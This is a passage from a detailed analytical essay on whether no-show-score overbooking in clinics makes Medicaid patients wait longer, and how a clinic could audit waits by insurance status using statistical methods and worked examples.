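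In Santa Clara Magazine, Michele Samorani, a critic of these systems, compares them to credit scoring: people with low scores are less likely to get a loan, and people with past no-shows are more likely to get an undesirable slot. The comparison helps the systems' defenders, since many people accept that lenders may treat applicants differently according to risk. But borrowers who default usually face consequences, while patients who miss a double-booked visit avoid the wait. In the threshold example, the risk of a longer wait falls on the 146 flagged patients who attend rather than the 79 who don't, so critics can fairly object that the system penalizes people for absences that did not happen.

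A clinic could reduce this problem by double-booking only patients who are almost certain to be absent. In the 2025 SickKids study, the best no-show model gave 96 of 16,277 test appointments a no-show probability above 90%. Families missed 89 of them, so double-booking all 96 would have affected only seven families who came. But at that cutoff the model would have caught only 89 of the 237 no-shows, and its accuracy may be inflated. The hospital's system replaced the time of a missed appointment with the time when staff recorded the absence, so the model may have learned partly from when staff made those records.

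Critics also argue that many absences are not the patient's fault. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues point out that lower-income families often have less flexible work, less paid time off and more difficulty getting to the hospital. Their data only partly support the point about travel, since families who lived farther away missed fewer appointments. The argument about work is stronger. It matters most when a score uses payer or neighborhood, because a Medicaid patient with no missed visits may get a higher score only because other Medicaid patients missed theirs.

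A salaried employee can often attend an appointment without losing pay, while an hourly worker loses wages for every extra hour. This weakens the efficiency argument that an hour in the waiting room costs more when the patient earns more, which Oostrom and colleagues mention without endorsing.

The best argument for overbooking is that it gets people seen sooner. In the five-patient example, booking a fifth person added a total of 34 minutes of expected waiting, shared among everyone who came. Without overbooking, that person might have waited weeks for another date. Low-income patients often have the longest delays. *Insurance Payor Status and Outcomes in Pediatric Sports-Related Injuries* cites a study in which publicly insured patients had their first clinic visit an average of 466 days after the injury, compared with 77 days for privately insured patients. (Some of that time may have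 passed before the families asked for an appointment.) In Hawaii, the average time to the next available dermatology appointment was 47 days with Medicaid and 38 days with private insurance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Samorani and Blount (2020), in *Machine Learning and Medical Appointment Scheduling*, warn that algorithms can create and perpetuate health inequalities. Fewer days until an appointment could reduce one such inequality, while longer waits in the clinic could increase another. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues accept that saving money and seeing more patients are reasonable goals, but object that disadvantaged patients may bear most of the inconvenience.

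The fairness of the trade depends largely on whether the patients who wait longer at the clinic also get earlier dates. At a safety-net clinic where 90% of patients are on Medicaid, a model that flags 40% of Medicaid patients and 15% of others would produce a flagged group that is 96% Medicaid patients. Medicaid patients would also get about 90% of the extra appointments if these were distributed in proportion to patient numbers, so the same group would have most of the longer waits and most of the earlier dates. At a practice where 10% of patients are on Medicaid, the same flagging rates would make them 23% of flagged patients, but they would get about 10% of the extra appointments.

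## Auditing waits by insurance status

A clinic that uses no-show scores to decide which appointments to double-book could probably find out within a few months whether its Medicaid patients wait longer, because its own records should contain most of the necessary information. It would need an outcome audit, which compares what happened to different groups of patients. The usual checks cover the software's inputs, code and accuracy, or the booking desk, and can miss a difference in waits. No clinic appears to have published an outcome audit of in-clinic waits by insurance status.

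### Why input reviews and test callers miss the effect

*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who oversee predictive software at 13 US medical centers. Those who talked about fairness mostly treated it as a property of the model. One asked developers whether the inputs included race or anything that could predict socioeconomic status. Another described a routine check for inputs, such as zip code, that can act as proxies for race.

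A review of this kind would find no payer field in the standard schedule cost, and it might find none in the no-show model either. A clinic can remove insurance from the model, as UCSF did, and the scores can still differ by payer because the model uses past no-shows. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure in software that selected patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs without using race or income, but it still reproduced the lower spending on Black patients, who had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Testing accuracy by payer would not reveal unequal waits either, since patients can get unequal slots even when the model is equally accurate for every payer.

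Obermeyer and colleagues rate no-show prediction as having a high risk of bias. They think a model should predict voluntary no-shows, but existing models predict all no-shows, including those caused by barriers that some groups face more than others. To test a model for bias, they take patients with the same score and compare groups on the outcome the model should predict. For no-shows, that would require knowing why each patient missed the visit. The test would suit a clinic that charges no-show fees. It suits overbooking less well, because a missed visit leaves the slot empty whatever the reason, and because the test doesn't measure how long patients wait.

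One person interviewed for *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* argued that patients likely to miss visits are "the worst people to get double-booked" if they do come, because they include people who need a wheelchair or have no transport. An outcome audit could test this prediction, which was based on reasoning.

Researchers often study access to care by having callers pose as patients. In AJMC's *Primary Care Appointment Availability Increased for New Medicaid Patients Under ACA*, callers told primary care practices in 10 states that they were new patients with either Medicaid or private insurance, then recorded whether they could get an appointment and how many days away it was. Between 2012–13 and 2016, availability for Medicaid callers rose by 5.4 percentage points, but waits of a week or less became 6.7 points less common. The method is good at detecting practices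 that refuse Medicaid patients or give them later dates.

It can't detect the effect of a no-show score, because an invented patient has no attendance history. Hathaway and colleagues report that records systems commonly use a simple rate as a guide to double-booking:

no-show rate = missed visits / (missed visits + attended visits)

A new patient has no past appointments, so this rate can't be calculated. A more complex model can score a new patient, but it has to do so without a history of no-shows, which is usually the strongest predictor. A caller offered a 9:30 appointment also can't tell whether someone else has the same slot or whether the clinic will add a second patient later. The caller never goes to the appointment, so there is no in-clinic wait to measure.

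### The records an audit needs

Auditors first have to establish whether the clinic uses a score to double-book at all. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that staff may not think of the tools they use as algorithms, and suggest searching the records system for fields with words such as "score", "risk" or "predict" in their names. The auditors then need one row per appointment, including missed and canceled ones, with these entries:

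| Record | Use in the audit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the request | Start of days to appointment | A new entry replaces the original date |
| Scheduled time | Earliest start of the wait | Rescheduling erases the first time |
| Check-in time | Start of the wait for late patients | Staff check patients in late or not at all |
| Time seen | End of the wait | The entry marks a room or a nurse, not the clinician |
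| Patients in the slot, at booking and on the day | Identifies undesirable slots | Duplicate orders look like two patients |
| No-show score at booking | Links the slot to the prediction | The software overwrites old scores |
| Payer at booking | Defines the groups | Billing staff update it later |
| Departure without being seen | Counts patients who gave up | Staff enter a no-show instead |

Auditors should classify each slot by how many patients had appointments in it just before the session began, and use attendance to explain the waits. The record made at booking isn't enough to identify every double-booked slot, because a patient may book an empty slot on Monday and be sharing it by Thursday. Even more double-booking would be missed if slots were classified by attendance alone. If each of the two patients in a shared slot has a 70% chance of coming, 30% of those who attend will be the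 only patient there, and their slot will appear single-booked.

Auditors also have to count patients rather than orders. In the hospital data used in *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, some patients had several orders for the same time, partly because staff split one exam into several. Removing duplicates cut the data from 252,718 orders to 157,200. An auditor who skipped this step could mistake one child with two scans for two children in the same slot.

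The audit has to use the score staff saw when they filled the slot. Marshfield recalculates its scores every weekday, so the last score on file may differ from the one that led to the double-booking. Auditors should also record which version of the model the clinic was running and how it defined a no-show. When Agovi and colleagues applied the no-show definition from the second version of Epic's model to the first version's scores, the scores ranked patients better, but using them to choose whom to contact no longer had any net benefit.

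A patient's payer can change between booking and billing. For example, a patient may book while uninsured and be on Medicaid by the time the bill goes out. Oostrom and colleagues identified payers from the bills, which works for completed visits but leaves out missed ones, because a missed visit usually has no insurance claim. To test what the scheduler did, an audit needs the payer on file when the clinic assigned the slot.

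Patient information that is recorded late can also distort an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) found that demographic data was recorded late for nearly three in four patients in a nationwide health dataset, and that the rate of delay varied by race. The resulting errors in measured disparities were fairly small nationally but varied more among states and individual practices. The study doesn't test payer, but a clinic that audits itself works at the practice level, where such errors matter most. The clinic can reduce the problem by saving a dated copy of each booking and counting patients with no recorded payer as a separate group.

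### Measuring the wait

The in-clinic wait is

wait = time seen − the later of scheduled time and check-in time

A patient with a 9:30 appointment who checks in at 9:10 and sees the clinician at 9:45 has waited 15 minutes, because the clinic had not promised to see the patient before 9:30. If the same patient checks in at 9:40, the wait is five minutes. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* instead measured waits from check-in to the start of the scan and found an average of about 32 minutes. That figure includes time families spent in the waiting room because they came early, so a group that tends to come early would appear to get worse service.

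The formula gives a negative wait when the clinician sees a patient before the scheduled time. Oostrom and colleagues found negative waits in 32.8% of visits, and Medicaid patients had fewer of them. If auditors include negative waits in the average, some of the gap will come from privately insured patients being seen early rather than Medicaid patients being kept waiting. It is better to set negative waits to zero and report the share of patients seen early separately.

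Late arrivals are harder to handle. In the same data, 37.1% of Medicaid patients and 33.5% of privately insured patients were late. When a late patient shares a slot, the clinician has often already started with the other patient, so both lateness and double-booking contribute to the wait. Excluding late patients would hide some of the harm from double-booking, while including them without comment would attribute delays caused by lateness to the schedule. The audit should report results for all patients and for punctual patients separately.

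The audit also needs to define precisely when the wait ends. *Behind the clock*, a study of a breast clinic, measures the wait until staff put the patient in an examination room. A nurse then assesses the patient for 5 to 30 minutes before the clinician sees them. In a double-booked clinic with two free rooms, staff could put both 9:30 patients in rooms on time and record no wait for either, even though one must wait for the clinician to finish with the other. The audit should therefore measure the wait until the clinician begins. If the clinic records only when patients are put in rooms, the results will understate the effect of double-booking.

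Timestamps that staff enter by hand are often missing. *Modeling the impact of COVID-19 on Retina Clinic Performance* found at least one missing timestamp in 36% of 1,670 visits. The share was 21% before the pandemic and 82% during it, when the clinic had reorganized its work. Some entries are wrong. At the cancer clinic in *Using patient flow analysis with real-time patient tracking*, staff sometimes did not check a patient out until the next day, so the researchers periodically reviewed the data by hand.

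Records systems automatically keep an audit log of what each user does and when, and these logs are more complete. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared such a log with observers' timings of 101 visits. The log contained every workflow step the researchers looked for. Check-in times differed from the observed times by about half a minute on average, and physicians' log-in times by less. Logging in isn't quite the same as starting to see the patient, but it is close enough for an audit of waits of 10 or 20 minutes.

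Oostrom and colleagues point out that inaccurate timestamps do not bias a comparison if the errors are similar for every group. That assumption is reasonable across thousands of practices but riskier in an audit of overbooking, because staff are probably most likely to skip an entry when the clinic is crowded. If Medicaid patients are more often in crowded sessions, more of their long waits will be missing from the records. Auditors can check this by comparing the share of incomplete records across payers and slot types.

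### Patients who leave or never arrive

Only patients who attend have a wait to measure, so an audit has to compare attended visits. It can therefore miss patients who stopped coming because of earlier waits. If a patient changes clinics after waiting two hours, the next year's average wait will fall.

Patients who check in but leave without being seen are easier to find. Epic's system can record them, since Agovi and colleagues list "left without being seen" as an appointment status separate from a no-show. These patients have no time seen, so the formula can't calculate their wait, and a simple analysis would drop the people who may have waited longest. Suppose that 4 of every 100 Medicaid patients leave after an hour and the other 96 wait 14 minutes on average. Counting the four as 60-minute waits raises the average to 15.8 minutes, so leaving them out could hide a gap of nearly two minutes.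 Even 15.8 is too low, because the four would have had to wait longer than an hour to be seen, and nobody knows how much longer.

If staff record such a patient as a no-show, the patient drops out of the audit and gets a higher no-show score next time. Auditors can find these cases by looking for appointments with both a check-in time and a no-show status. This wouldn't work at SickKids, whose system also fills in a check-in time for patients who never came.

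### What to compare

An audit of overbooking should report at least six figures for each payer:

- the share of attended visits in undesirable slots, meaning overbooked slots and the slots right after them
- the mean wait
- the median wait
- the share of patients who wait more than 30 minutes
- the share who leave without being seen
- the average number of days to appointment

The share in undesirable slots most directly reflects the scheduler's decisions, and the waits measure how those decisions affect patients. The median wait is useful because a few wrong timestamps hardly affect it, but it can mislead. In Oostrom and colleagues' data, Medicare patients had a shorter median wait than privately insured patients (3.3 minutes compared with 4.1), but more of them waited over 20 minutes (18.1% compared with 16.3%). An audit that reported only medians would have made Medicare patients appear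 better served. Most of that difference came from age, which is one reason to keep Medicare separate when comparing Medicaid with private insurance.

Days to appointment belongs on the list because overbooking can give patients earlier dates. If Medicaid patients wait two minutes longer in the clinic but get their appointments five days sooner, reporting only the two minutes would be unfair to the clinic. The two figures should stay separate because patients would weigh them differently, since getting care five days sooner may matter little for a routine checkup but a great deal to someone in pain.

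The records can easily understate days to appointment. At SickKids, a missed visit created a duplicate order with the same date as the appointment, so every no-show appeared to have been booked that day. If all patients at a clinic with this problem waited 30 days and missed visits at the Kansas City rates, the average recorded wait would be 20.3 days for Medicaid patients and 24.8 for Blue Cross patients. Medicaid patients would seem to wait more than four days less, only because they missed more visits.

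An audit that tests six measures can easily produce a finding by chance alone. If each measure had a 5% risk of a false alarm and the measures were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 26%. The measures are related, so the true risk is lower, but auditors should still choose the main measure before they look at the data.

### What a two-minute gap can hide

Suppose that 25% of attended Medicaid visits and 10% of attended privately insured visits fall in undesirable slots. Patients in those slots wait 25 minutes on average, and everyone else waits 12, whatever their insurance. The averages are:

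- Medicaid: 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 12 = 15.25 minutes
- private insurance: 0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 12 = 13.3 minutes

The 1.95-minute gap in average waits comes from much longer waits at a minority of Medicaid visits. If Medicaid patients had the same share of undesirable slots as privately insured patients, 15 of every 100 Medicaid visits would move to better slots, and those patients would wait an average of 13 minutes less. Waits at the other 85 would not change. A manager who looks only at the average could reasonably regard the gap as trivial and miss the harm to the patients in those 15 visits.

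Waits also vary within undesirable slots, because a patient may not wait at all if the other patient booked in the slot doesn't show up. If 40% of patients in undesirable slots wait more than 30 minutes, compared with 8% elsewhere, then 16% of Medicaid patients and 11.2% of privately insured patients wait that long. Medicaid patients' mean wait is 15% longer, but they are 43% more likely to wait more than 30 minutes. For an hourly worker who has to be back by a certain time, the likelihood of a long wait probably matters more than the mean.

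A small gap in the mean is also hard to detect. If individual waits have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the number of attended visits needed in each group is

n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a true gap of two minutes. A clinic with 100 attended visits a day, 30 of them by Medicaid patients, would need about ten weeks. The same calculation requires far fewer visits for the other measures:

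| Measure | Medicaid | Private insurance | Visits needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 2 minutes longer | | 1,570 |
| Share waiting over 30 minutes | 16% | 11.2% | about 800 |
| Share in undesirable slots | 25% | 10% | about 100 |

A clinic could therefore find out within a week or so whether its schedule puts Medicaid patients in worse slots, long before it could show that they wait longer. A small practice may never collect 1,570 Medicaid visits under the same scheduling rules, but it can still check which slots its Medicaid patients get.

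These numbers assume that each visit is independent of the others, which is wrong when a clinician who starts late delays everyone that morning. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attended visits in a session and ρ is the correlation between the waits of patients in the same session. With ten visits and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the audit needs about 2,980 visits per group. This is the right correction if each session has patients of only one payer. If Medicaid and privately insured patients attend the same sessions, a late start delays both, and comparing patients within a session removes much of the problem.

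Ignoring similarities among patients of the same practice can make weak evidence look conclusive. Oostrom and colleagues found an unadjusted 1.7-point gap in long waits across 15.8 million visits. If the visits had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.03 points. The published standard error was 0.68 points, roughly 25 times as large, presumably because it allowed for these similarities. Millions of visits to a few thousand practices contain much less information about payers than the same number of independent visits would.

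### Splitting the gap by slot type

Once auditors have found a gap, they can calculate how much of it comes from which slots patients get and how much from different waits in the same kind of slot:

gap = (m − p) × d + a × g₁ + (1 − a) × g₂

Here m is the share of attended Medicaid visits that are in undesirable slots, p is the same share for privately insured visits, and a is the average of m and p. The term d is the extra wait in an undesirable slot, averaged over the two payers. The difference between Medicaid and private waits is g₁ within undesirable slots and g₂ within all other slots. The first term of the formula is the slot part of the gap, and the last two terms together are the within-slot part.

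In the two-minute example, patients in the same kind of slot wait equally long, so g₁ and g₂ are zero. The slot part is 0.15 × 13 = 1.95 minutes, which is the whole gap. Now suppose Medicaid patients wait 27 minutes in undesirable slots and 13 elsewhere, while the privately insured still wait 25 and 12. The average waits are 16.5 and 13.3 minutes, so the gap is 3.2 minutes:

- slot part: 0.15 × 13.5 = 2.0 minutes
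- within-slot part: 0.175 × 2 + 0.825 × 1 = 1.2 minutes

About 63% of this gap comes from the two groups having different mixes of slots. Changing the scheduler could remove at most that part, and only if the scheduler caused the difference in slots, which has to be shown separately. The other 1.2 minutes would remain even if both groups had the same mix. They might come from late arrivals, a receptionist who lets some patients go first, or clinicians who usually run late and see more Medicaid patients.

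The two parts can also have opposite signs. If an optimizer has paired the patients least likely to attend with each other, a Medicaid patient whose slot-mate has a 70% chance of attending will face a collision less often than a privately insured patient whose slot-mate has a 90% chance. Medicaid patients could then be in shared slots more often but wait less when they are in one. The total gap would look small, and a clinic that reported only the total would miss the difference in how it assigns slots.

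Two slot types may be too few. A collision at 9:30 can still delay patients at 10:30, whose slots count as ordinary under this definition, so some of the scheduler's effect is counted in g₂. Waits also vary by time of day. In the data of Oostrom and colleagues, 14.4% of patients with appointments before 10 a.m. waited more than 20 minutes, compared with 19.5% of those between 10 a.m. and noon. Auditors can use more types, such as early and late slots of each kind. For each type, they multiply the difference in shares by the average wait and the difference in waits by the average share, then add up all the products. The number of visits limits how many types they can use, because an average from a dozen patients is mostly noise.

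### Who could run an audit

Hospitals have the best access to the data for an audit because their own systems hold the schedule, scores, payers and timestamps, but many lack the staff. One medical center in *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* had about half of a statistician's time, plus the time of two other people, to evaluate its models, and interviewees expected smaller hospitals to use whatever the vendor supplied without testing it. Only 4 of the 13 centers in the study made bias or equity a priority in overseeing these tools. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend putting a senior executive in charge of an inventory of algorithms and repeating audits regularly.

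In the most relevant recent audit, staff at a safety-net health system and outside colleagues tested a commercial no-show model and published unflattering results (Agovi et al., 2025). They were interested in choosing whom to contact, so they had no reason to measure waits. But the system had so many self-pay and charity care patients that they could have made a useful comparison by payer.

A vendor could run the same analysis for hundreds of clinics at once, which would solve the small-sample problem. Oostrom and colleagues got their data from a vendor, athenahealth, whose software had already recorded check-ins and the start of each visit. A vendor that sells no-show scores could add to such data the score and the number of patients booked into each slot. But that vendor has a commercial reason not to publish a bad result, so its findings would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat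 the analysis.

Medicaid plans have a direct interest in how long their members wait, but their claims data are poorly suited to measuring it. A claim identifies the patient and the date but not the scheduled time or the wait, and claims cover only visits that took place. A plan with no private customers also cannot compare its members' waits with those of privately insured patients. Plans could instead use their contracts to require clinics to report waits by payer.

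Regulators can require records that a clinic would not volunteer, and they can compare clinics that double-book by no-show score with clinics that don't. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote their guide partly for regulators and suggest that it could help with civil investigations. California's attorney general has opened a statewide inquiry into racial bias in health care algorithms. A regulator investigating overbooking would need occupancy data and timestamps as well as the model's documentation, because the documentation alone could look faultless.

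Outside researchers are the most independent auditors, but they need someone else to supply the data. The athenahealth data had no patient names and did not identify practices or clinicians, but the researchers could compare patients of the same clinician. An audit of overbooking could use the same arrangement, with codes in place of names and waits in minutes instead of exact times of day.

Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, recommend that health systems, vendors and researchers all routinely compare outcomes between advantaged and marginalized patients, including those with lower incomes. They were members of a panel convened by two US health agencies. Their recommendation covers health care algorithms in general, and they don't specify which outcomes to compare for a scheduling tool. A health system could therefore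 follow it by checking only whether patients eventually received care, without measuring how long they waited.

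## Separating the scheduler's effect from other causes

Medicaid patients may wait longer because the scheduler gives them worse slots. They may also wait longer because they go to busier clinics, need longer visits, arrive late more often, or are passed over when a receptionist lets someone else go first. Auditors can adjust for some of these causes by comparing patients who are alike in other respects, but adjusting for the wrong things can hide the scheduler's effect. They can get stronger evidence by changing the no-show scores or the schedule and observing how waits change.

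### What to adjust for

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two mistakes. Omitted-variable bias comes from leaving out a relevant difference between groups, such as one group's longer visits. Included-variable bias comes from adjusting for something that is part of the problem. Their example is an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers although the diploma had little to do with the job. Comparing only workers with the same education would hide the harm the rule caused.

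An audit of waits can usually adjust safely for facts settled before the scheduler assigned a slot, but adjusting for the results of the scheduler's decisions removes part of the effect the audit is meant to measure.

| Possible cause of a longer wait | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Busier clinic or clinician | Yes | A scheduler that works within one clinician's day can't cause it |
| Planned type and length of visit | Yes | The clinic knows these before it assigns a slot |
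| Actual length of visit | No | A clinician who is running behind may cut visits short |
| Late arrival | Report both ways | Lateness adds to delays, but the time of the slot may affect who is late |
| Time of day | Only if patients choose their times | An optimizer may have chosen the time |
| No-show score and its inputs | Report both ways | The score is the path from payer to slot |
| Number of patients in the slot | No | This is the scheduler's own decision |

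Controlling for time of day can remove part of the scheduler's effect from the comparison. In the five-patient example, the optimizer gave the 9:00 slot, where nobody waits, to a reliable patient. Comparing only patients with 9:00 appointments would hide that advantage.

Comparing patients within the same session can also hide an effect. Suppose a clinic adds extra patients to sessions with many high no-show scores. A session with eight Medicaid and two privately insured patients gets extra patients, and everyone waits 20 minutes. A session with two Medicaid and eight privately insured patients gets none, and everyone waits 10 minutes. Medicaid patients wait 18 minutes on average and privately insured patients wait 12, but there is no gap within either session. Auditors therefore need to know whether the scores decide who gets which slot, which sessions get extra patients, or both.

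Adjustment can widen a gap rather than narrow it, as it did with the Medicaid gap in long waits that Oostrom and colleagues found. Also adjusting for patients' diagnoses changed the gap only from 3.4 to 3.2 percentage points, so differences in illness probably explain little of it.

### The gap with and without the score

An audit should report the gap before and after adjusting for the no-show score. The unadjusted gap measures how much longer Medicaid patients wait than otherwise similar privately insured patients, including any effect of the score. The adjusted gap measures the difference that remains among patients with the same score. If the gap is three minutes before the adjustment and zero after it, Medicaid patients still wait three minutes longer, and the adjustment shows only that the difference is associated with the scores.

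*On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (2018) addresses the same problem with a causal diagram. Direct discrimination is an arrow from a person's group to their ranking, and indirect discrimination is a path through other traits. The total effect of group membership generally measures neither correctly, so one overall figure can't distinguish a rule based on payer from a no-show score that tracks payer.

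The difference between the unadjusted and adjusted gaps is only a rough estimate of the scheduler's effect. Patients with high no-show scores may also arrive late more often, and adjusting for the score would then remove some of the delay caused by lateness too.

### The equal-score test

To look for an explicit payer rule, auditors can ask whether payer still predicts an undesirable slot among patients with equal scores. The test should include missed appointments, because the clinic assigned those slots before anyone knew who would come. Following the approach of Jung and colleagues, auditors can fit this equation:

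ln(odds of an undesirable slot) = g(score) + θ × Medicaid

Here g is a curve fitted to the data, and Medicaid is 1 for Medicaid patients and 0 for privately insured patients. If θ is zero, patients with the same score have the same chance of an undesirable slot regardless of insurance. If θ is positive, something other than the score is putting Medicaid patients in worse slots.

A made-up clinic has 40 sessions, each with five Medicaid and five privately insured patients. One slot in each session is double-booked, so three patients are in undesirable slots. In every session, three Medicaid patients and one privately insured patient have a no-show score of 40%, and the other six patients have a score of 10%. The clinic's records show:

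| Score | Payer | Appointments | In undesirable slots | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Medicaid | 120 | 75 (62.5%) | 36 (30%) |
| 40% | Private | 40 | 21 (52.5%) | 16 (40%) |
| 10% | Medicaid | 80 | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| 10% | Private | 160 | 16 (10%) | 16 (10%) |

Overall, 41.5% of Medicaid appointments and 18.5% of privately insured ones were in undesirable slots. The data set is small, but the 23-point gap is still clear, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 32 points, assuming the appointments are independent.

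The equal-score test is less conclusive. Among patients with a score of 10%, the chance of an undesirable slot was the same for both payer groups. Among those with a score of 40%, it was 10 percentage points higher for Medicaid patients, but the confidence interval runs from about −8 to 28 points. Averaged over all 400 appointments, the equal-score gap is 4 points, with an interval from −5 to 13. Most of the 23-point gap is therefore associated with differences in scores, but the test can't rule out an additional preference for privately insured patients.

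The 10-point difference could be due to chance, a payer rule, or staff who move privately insured patients out of shared slots. The audit would need about 380 high-scoring appointments for each payer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, but this clinic had only 40 from privately insured patients.

Real no-show scores take many values, and grouping them too coarsely can produce a false finding. If Medicaid patients in a "35–45%" group mostly have scores near 45% and privately insured patients mostly have scores near 35%, an optimizer will treat them differently even if it has no rule about insurance. Its treatment of a patient also depends on who else is in the session, because a score of 25% may be the highest in one session and the lowest in another. Auditors should therefore compare patients in the same session or account for each patient's rank within it.

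Even a precise estimate of zero from the equal-score test would not prove that the software doesn't use insurance. If the no-show model takes insurance as an input, as Epic's does, insurance affects the score itself, and the test removes that effect from the estimate.

### Checking calibration by payer

The equal-score test assumes that a given score corresponds to the same no-show risk for every payer. Auditors check this by comparing predicted and actual no-show rates among Medicaid and privately insured patients with the same score.

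In the made-up clinic, a score of 40% implies 48 no-shows among the 120 high-scoring Medicaid appointments, but patients missed only 36. If the scores were right, an error this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The 40 high-scoring privately insured appointments had the predicted 16 no-shows. The clinic was therefore double-booking these Medicaid patients more than their 30% no-show rate warranted.

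In a Fort Worth study, Agovi and colleagues grouped Asian, Native American and multiracial patients with patients whose race was not recorded. Epic's model predicted 27% more no-shows in this group than occurred. Double-booking based on these predictions would have put these patients in shared slots too often.

Auditors should compare no-show rates among patients with the same score, not among everyone the clinic double-booked. Suppose a clinic double-books all patients with a score above 30%, and the scores are accurate. If the Medicaid patients above the cutoff all have scores of 50% and the privately insured patients above it all have scores of 35%, the Medicaid patients will miss a larger share of their visits. The clinic would seem to use a lower cutoff for privately insured patients, even though it applied the same one to everyone. Jung and colleagues describe the same problem in tests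 of bank lending that compare repayment rates by race.

This method estimates each person's risk afresh from all available information, including group membership, instead of relying on the decision-maker's own score. It then compares people with equal estimated risk. In the made-up clinic, it would estimate the risk at 30% for the high-scoring Medicaid patients and 40% for the high-scoring privately insured patients. The Medicaid patients were more likely to attend but still got undesirable slots more often. Auditors who adjust only for the software's score partly hide this disparity.

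The choice of method can change the findings substantially. Using data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, Jung and colleagues compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon and found much larger racial disparities in searches than a standard analysis that adjusted for every recorded trait. Their method also checks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the result. An audit of appointment slots needs that check because receptionists may know things that aren't in the records, such as that a patient needs to leave by noon.

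### Changing only the payer in a test record

Auditors can test directly whether the software uses a patient's insurance status. They copy patient records into a test version of the system, change the payer from private insurance to Medicaid, leave everything else the same, and run the software again. If the no-show score or the appointment slot changes, the software is using the payer. Running the prediction model and the scheduling optimizer separately shows which of them is responsible.

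This works like a hiring experiment in which researchers send out identical résumés under different names. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) explains that such experiments find only direct discrimination, meaning different treatment because of group membership itself. They miss disadvantages that affect the decision through other information, such as when Black applicants have less work experience because earlier employers denied it to them.

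A payer swap has the same limitation, because a model that tracks insurance only through proxies will pass. The swap also doesn't test what staff do when they can see a patient's payer. Some altered records describe unlikely patients, such as a full-time hospital executive on Medicaid, for whom the model's predictions may be unreliable.

Bohren and colleagues extended the experiment to capture indirect effects. They showed hiring managers three sets of résumés: white names with work experience typical of white applicants, Black names with the same experience, and Black names with the experience Black applicants would have after earlier discrimination. Changing only the name had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Changing the experience as well lowered the managers' hiring ratings by about 20% of a standard deviation.

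A scheduling audit could run three versions of a patient record through the scheduler. The first has private insurance and an attendance history typical of privately insured patients. The second changes only the payer, to Medicaid. The third also replaces the attendance history with one drawn at random from the clinic's Medicaid patients. A change in appointment slots that appears only in the third version comes from the attendance history.

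Whether that change is unfair depends on which patients count as equal. Two patients may count as equal because they have the same record of missed visits, or because they would attend equally often if both had a car. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers have to state which definition they are using.

### Replaying past sessions

In a replay, auditors rerun the optimizer on past sessions, once with the original scores and once with the same show probability for every patient. Any difference between the two sets of schedules comes from the individual scores.

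For the made-up clinic, the original scores would lead the optimizer to fill the three undesirable places in each session with three of the four high-scoring patients. Auditors can also run it with the Medicaid patients' 40% scores corrected to 30%. The share of each payer's appointments in undesirable slots would be:

| Schedule | Medicaid | Private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with original scores | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
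| Replay with corrected scores | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Replay with one common probability | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Actual schedule | 41.5% | 18.5% | 23 points |

The individual scores account for the whole 30-point gap in the software's schedules. A third of the gap comes from overestimating Medicaid patients' no-shows, and the rest comes from real differences in attendance.

The replay also suggests why the result of the equal-score test was ambiguous. Among high-scoring patients, the software would have put 90 with Medicaid and 30 with private insurance in undesirable slots, but the actual numbers were 75 and 21. Staff apparently moved 17% of the Medicaid patients and 30% of the privately insured patients to better slots. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the booking log should show who made each change.

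When every patient has the same no-show probability, some programs will use the order of the booking list, which could favor one payer if its patients tend to call earlier. Auditors should shuffle the list, repeat the replay many times and average the results, because a single random assignment in the made-up clinic could easily leave a gap of five points in either direction.

Samorani and colleagues made this comparison by giving every patient the average show probability, and the racial gap disappeared. Shanklin and colleagues report that the schedules with one common probability were 14% worse on the clinic's cost formula. A clinic that replays its own sessions would therefore also learn how much the individual scores improve its schedules on that formula.

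A replay requires the scores from the time of booking and a working copy of the optimizer with the same weights. It is much less reliable for a system like Ardent's, where staff choose the slots themselves after seeing the scores, because auditors would have to guess what staff would have done without the scores. A replay also can't show how patients would have reacted to different appointment times, and any waits it produces are calculated rather than observed.

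### Comparing patients on either side of a cutoff

If a clinic double-books everyone with a no-show score of 40% or more, patients with scores of 39% and 41% are nearly alike but get different slots. Comparing their actual waits shows how much waiting the double-booking adds. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* distinguishes sharp designs, in which the cutoff fully determines treatment, from fuzzy ones, in which it only changes the probability. In a fuzzy design, auditors divide the jump in waits by the jump in double-booking:

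effect of double-booking = (average wait just above − average wait just below) / (share double-booked just above − share double-booked just below)

If staff double-book 20% of patients just below the cutoff and 60% of those just above it, and the two groups wait an average of 14 and 18 minutes, then double-booking adds 4 / 0.4 = 10 minutes to a patient's wait.

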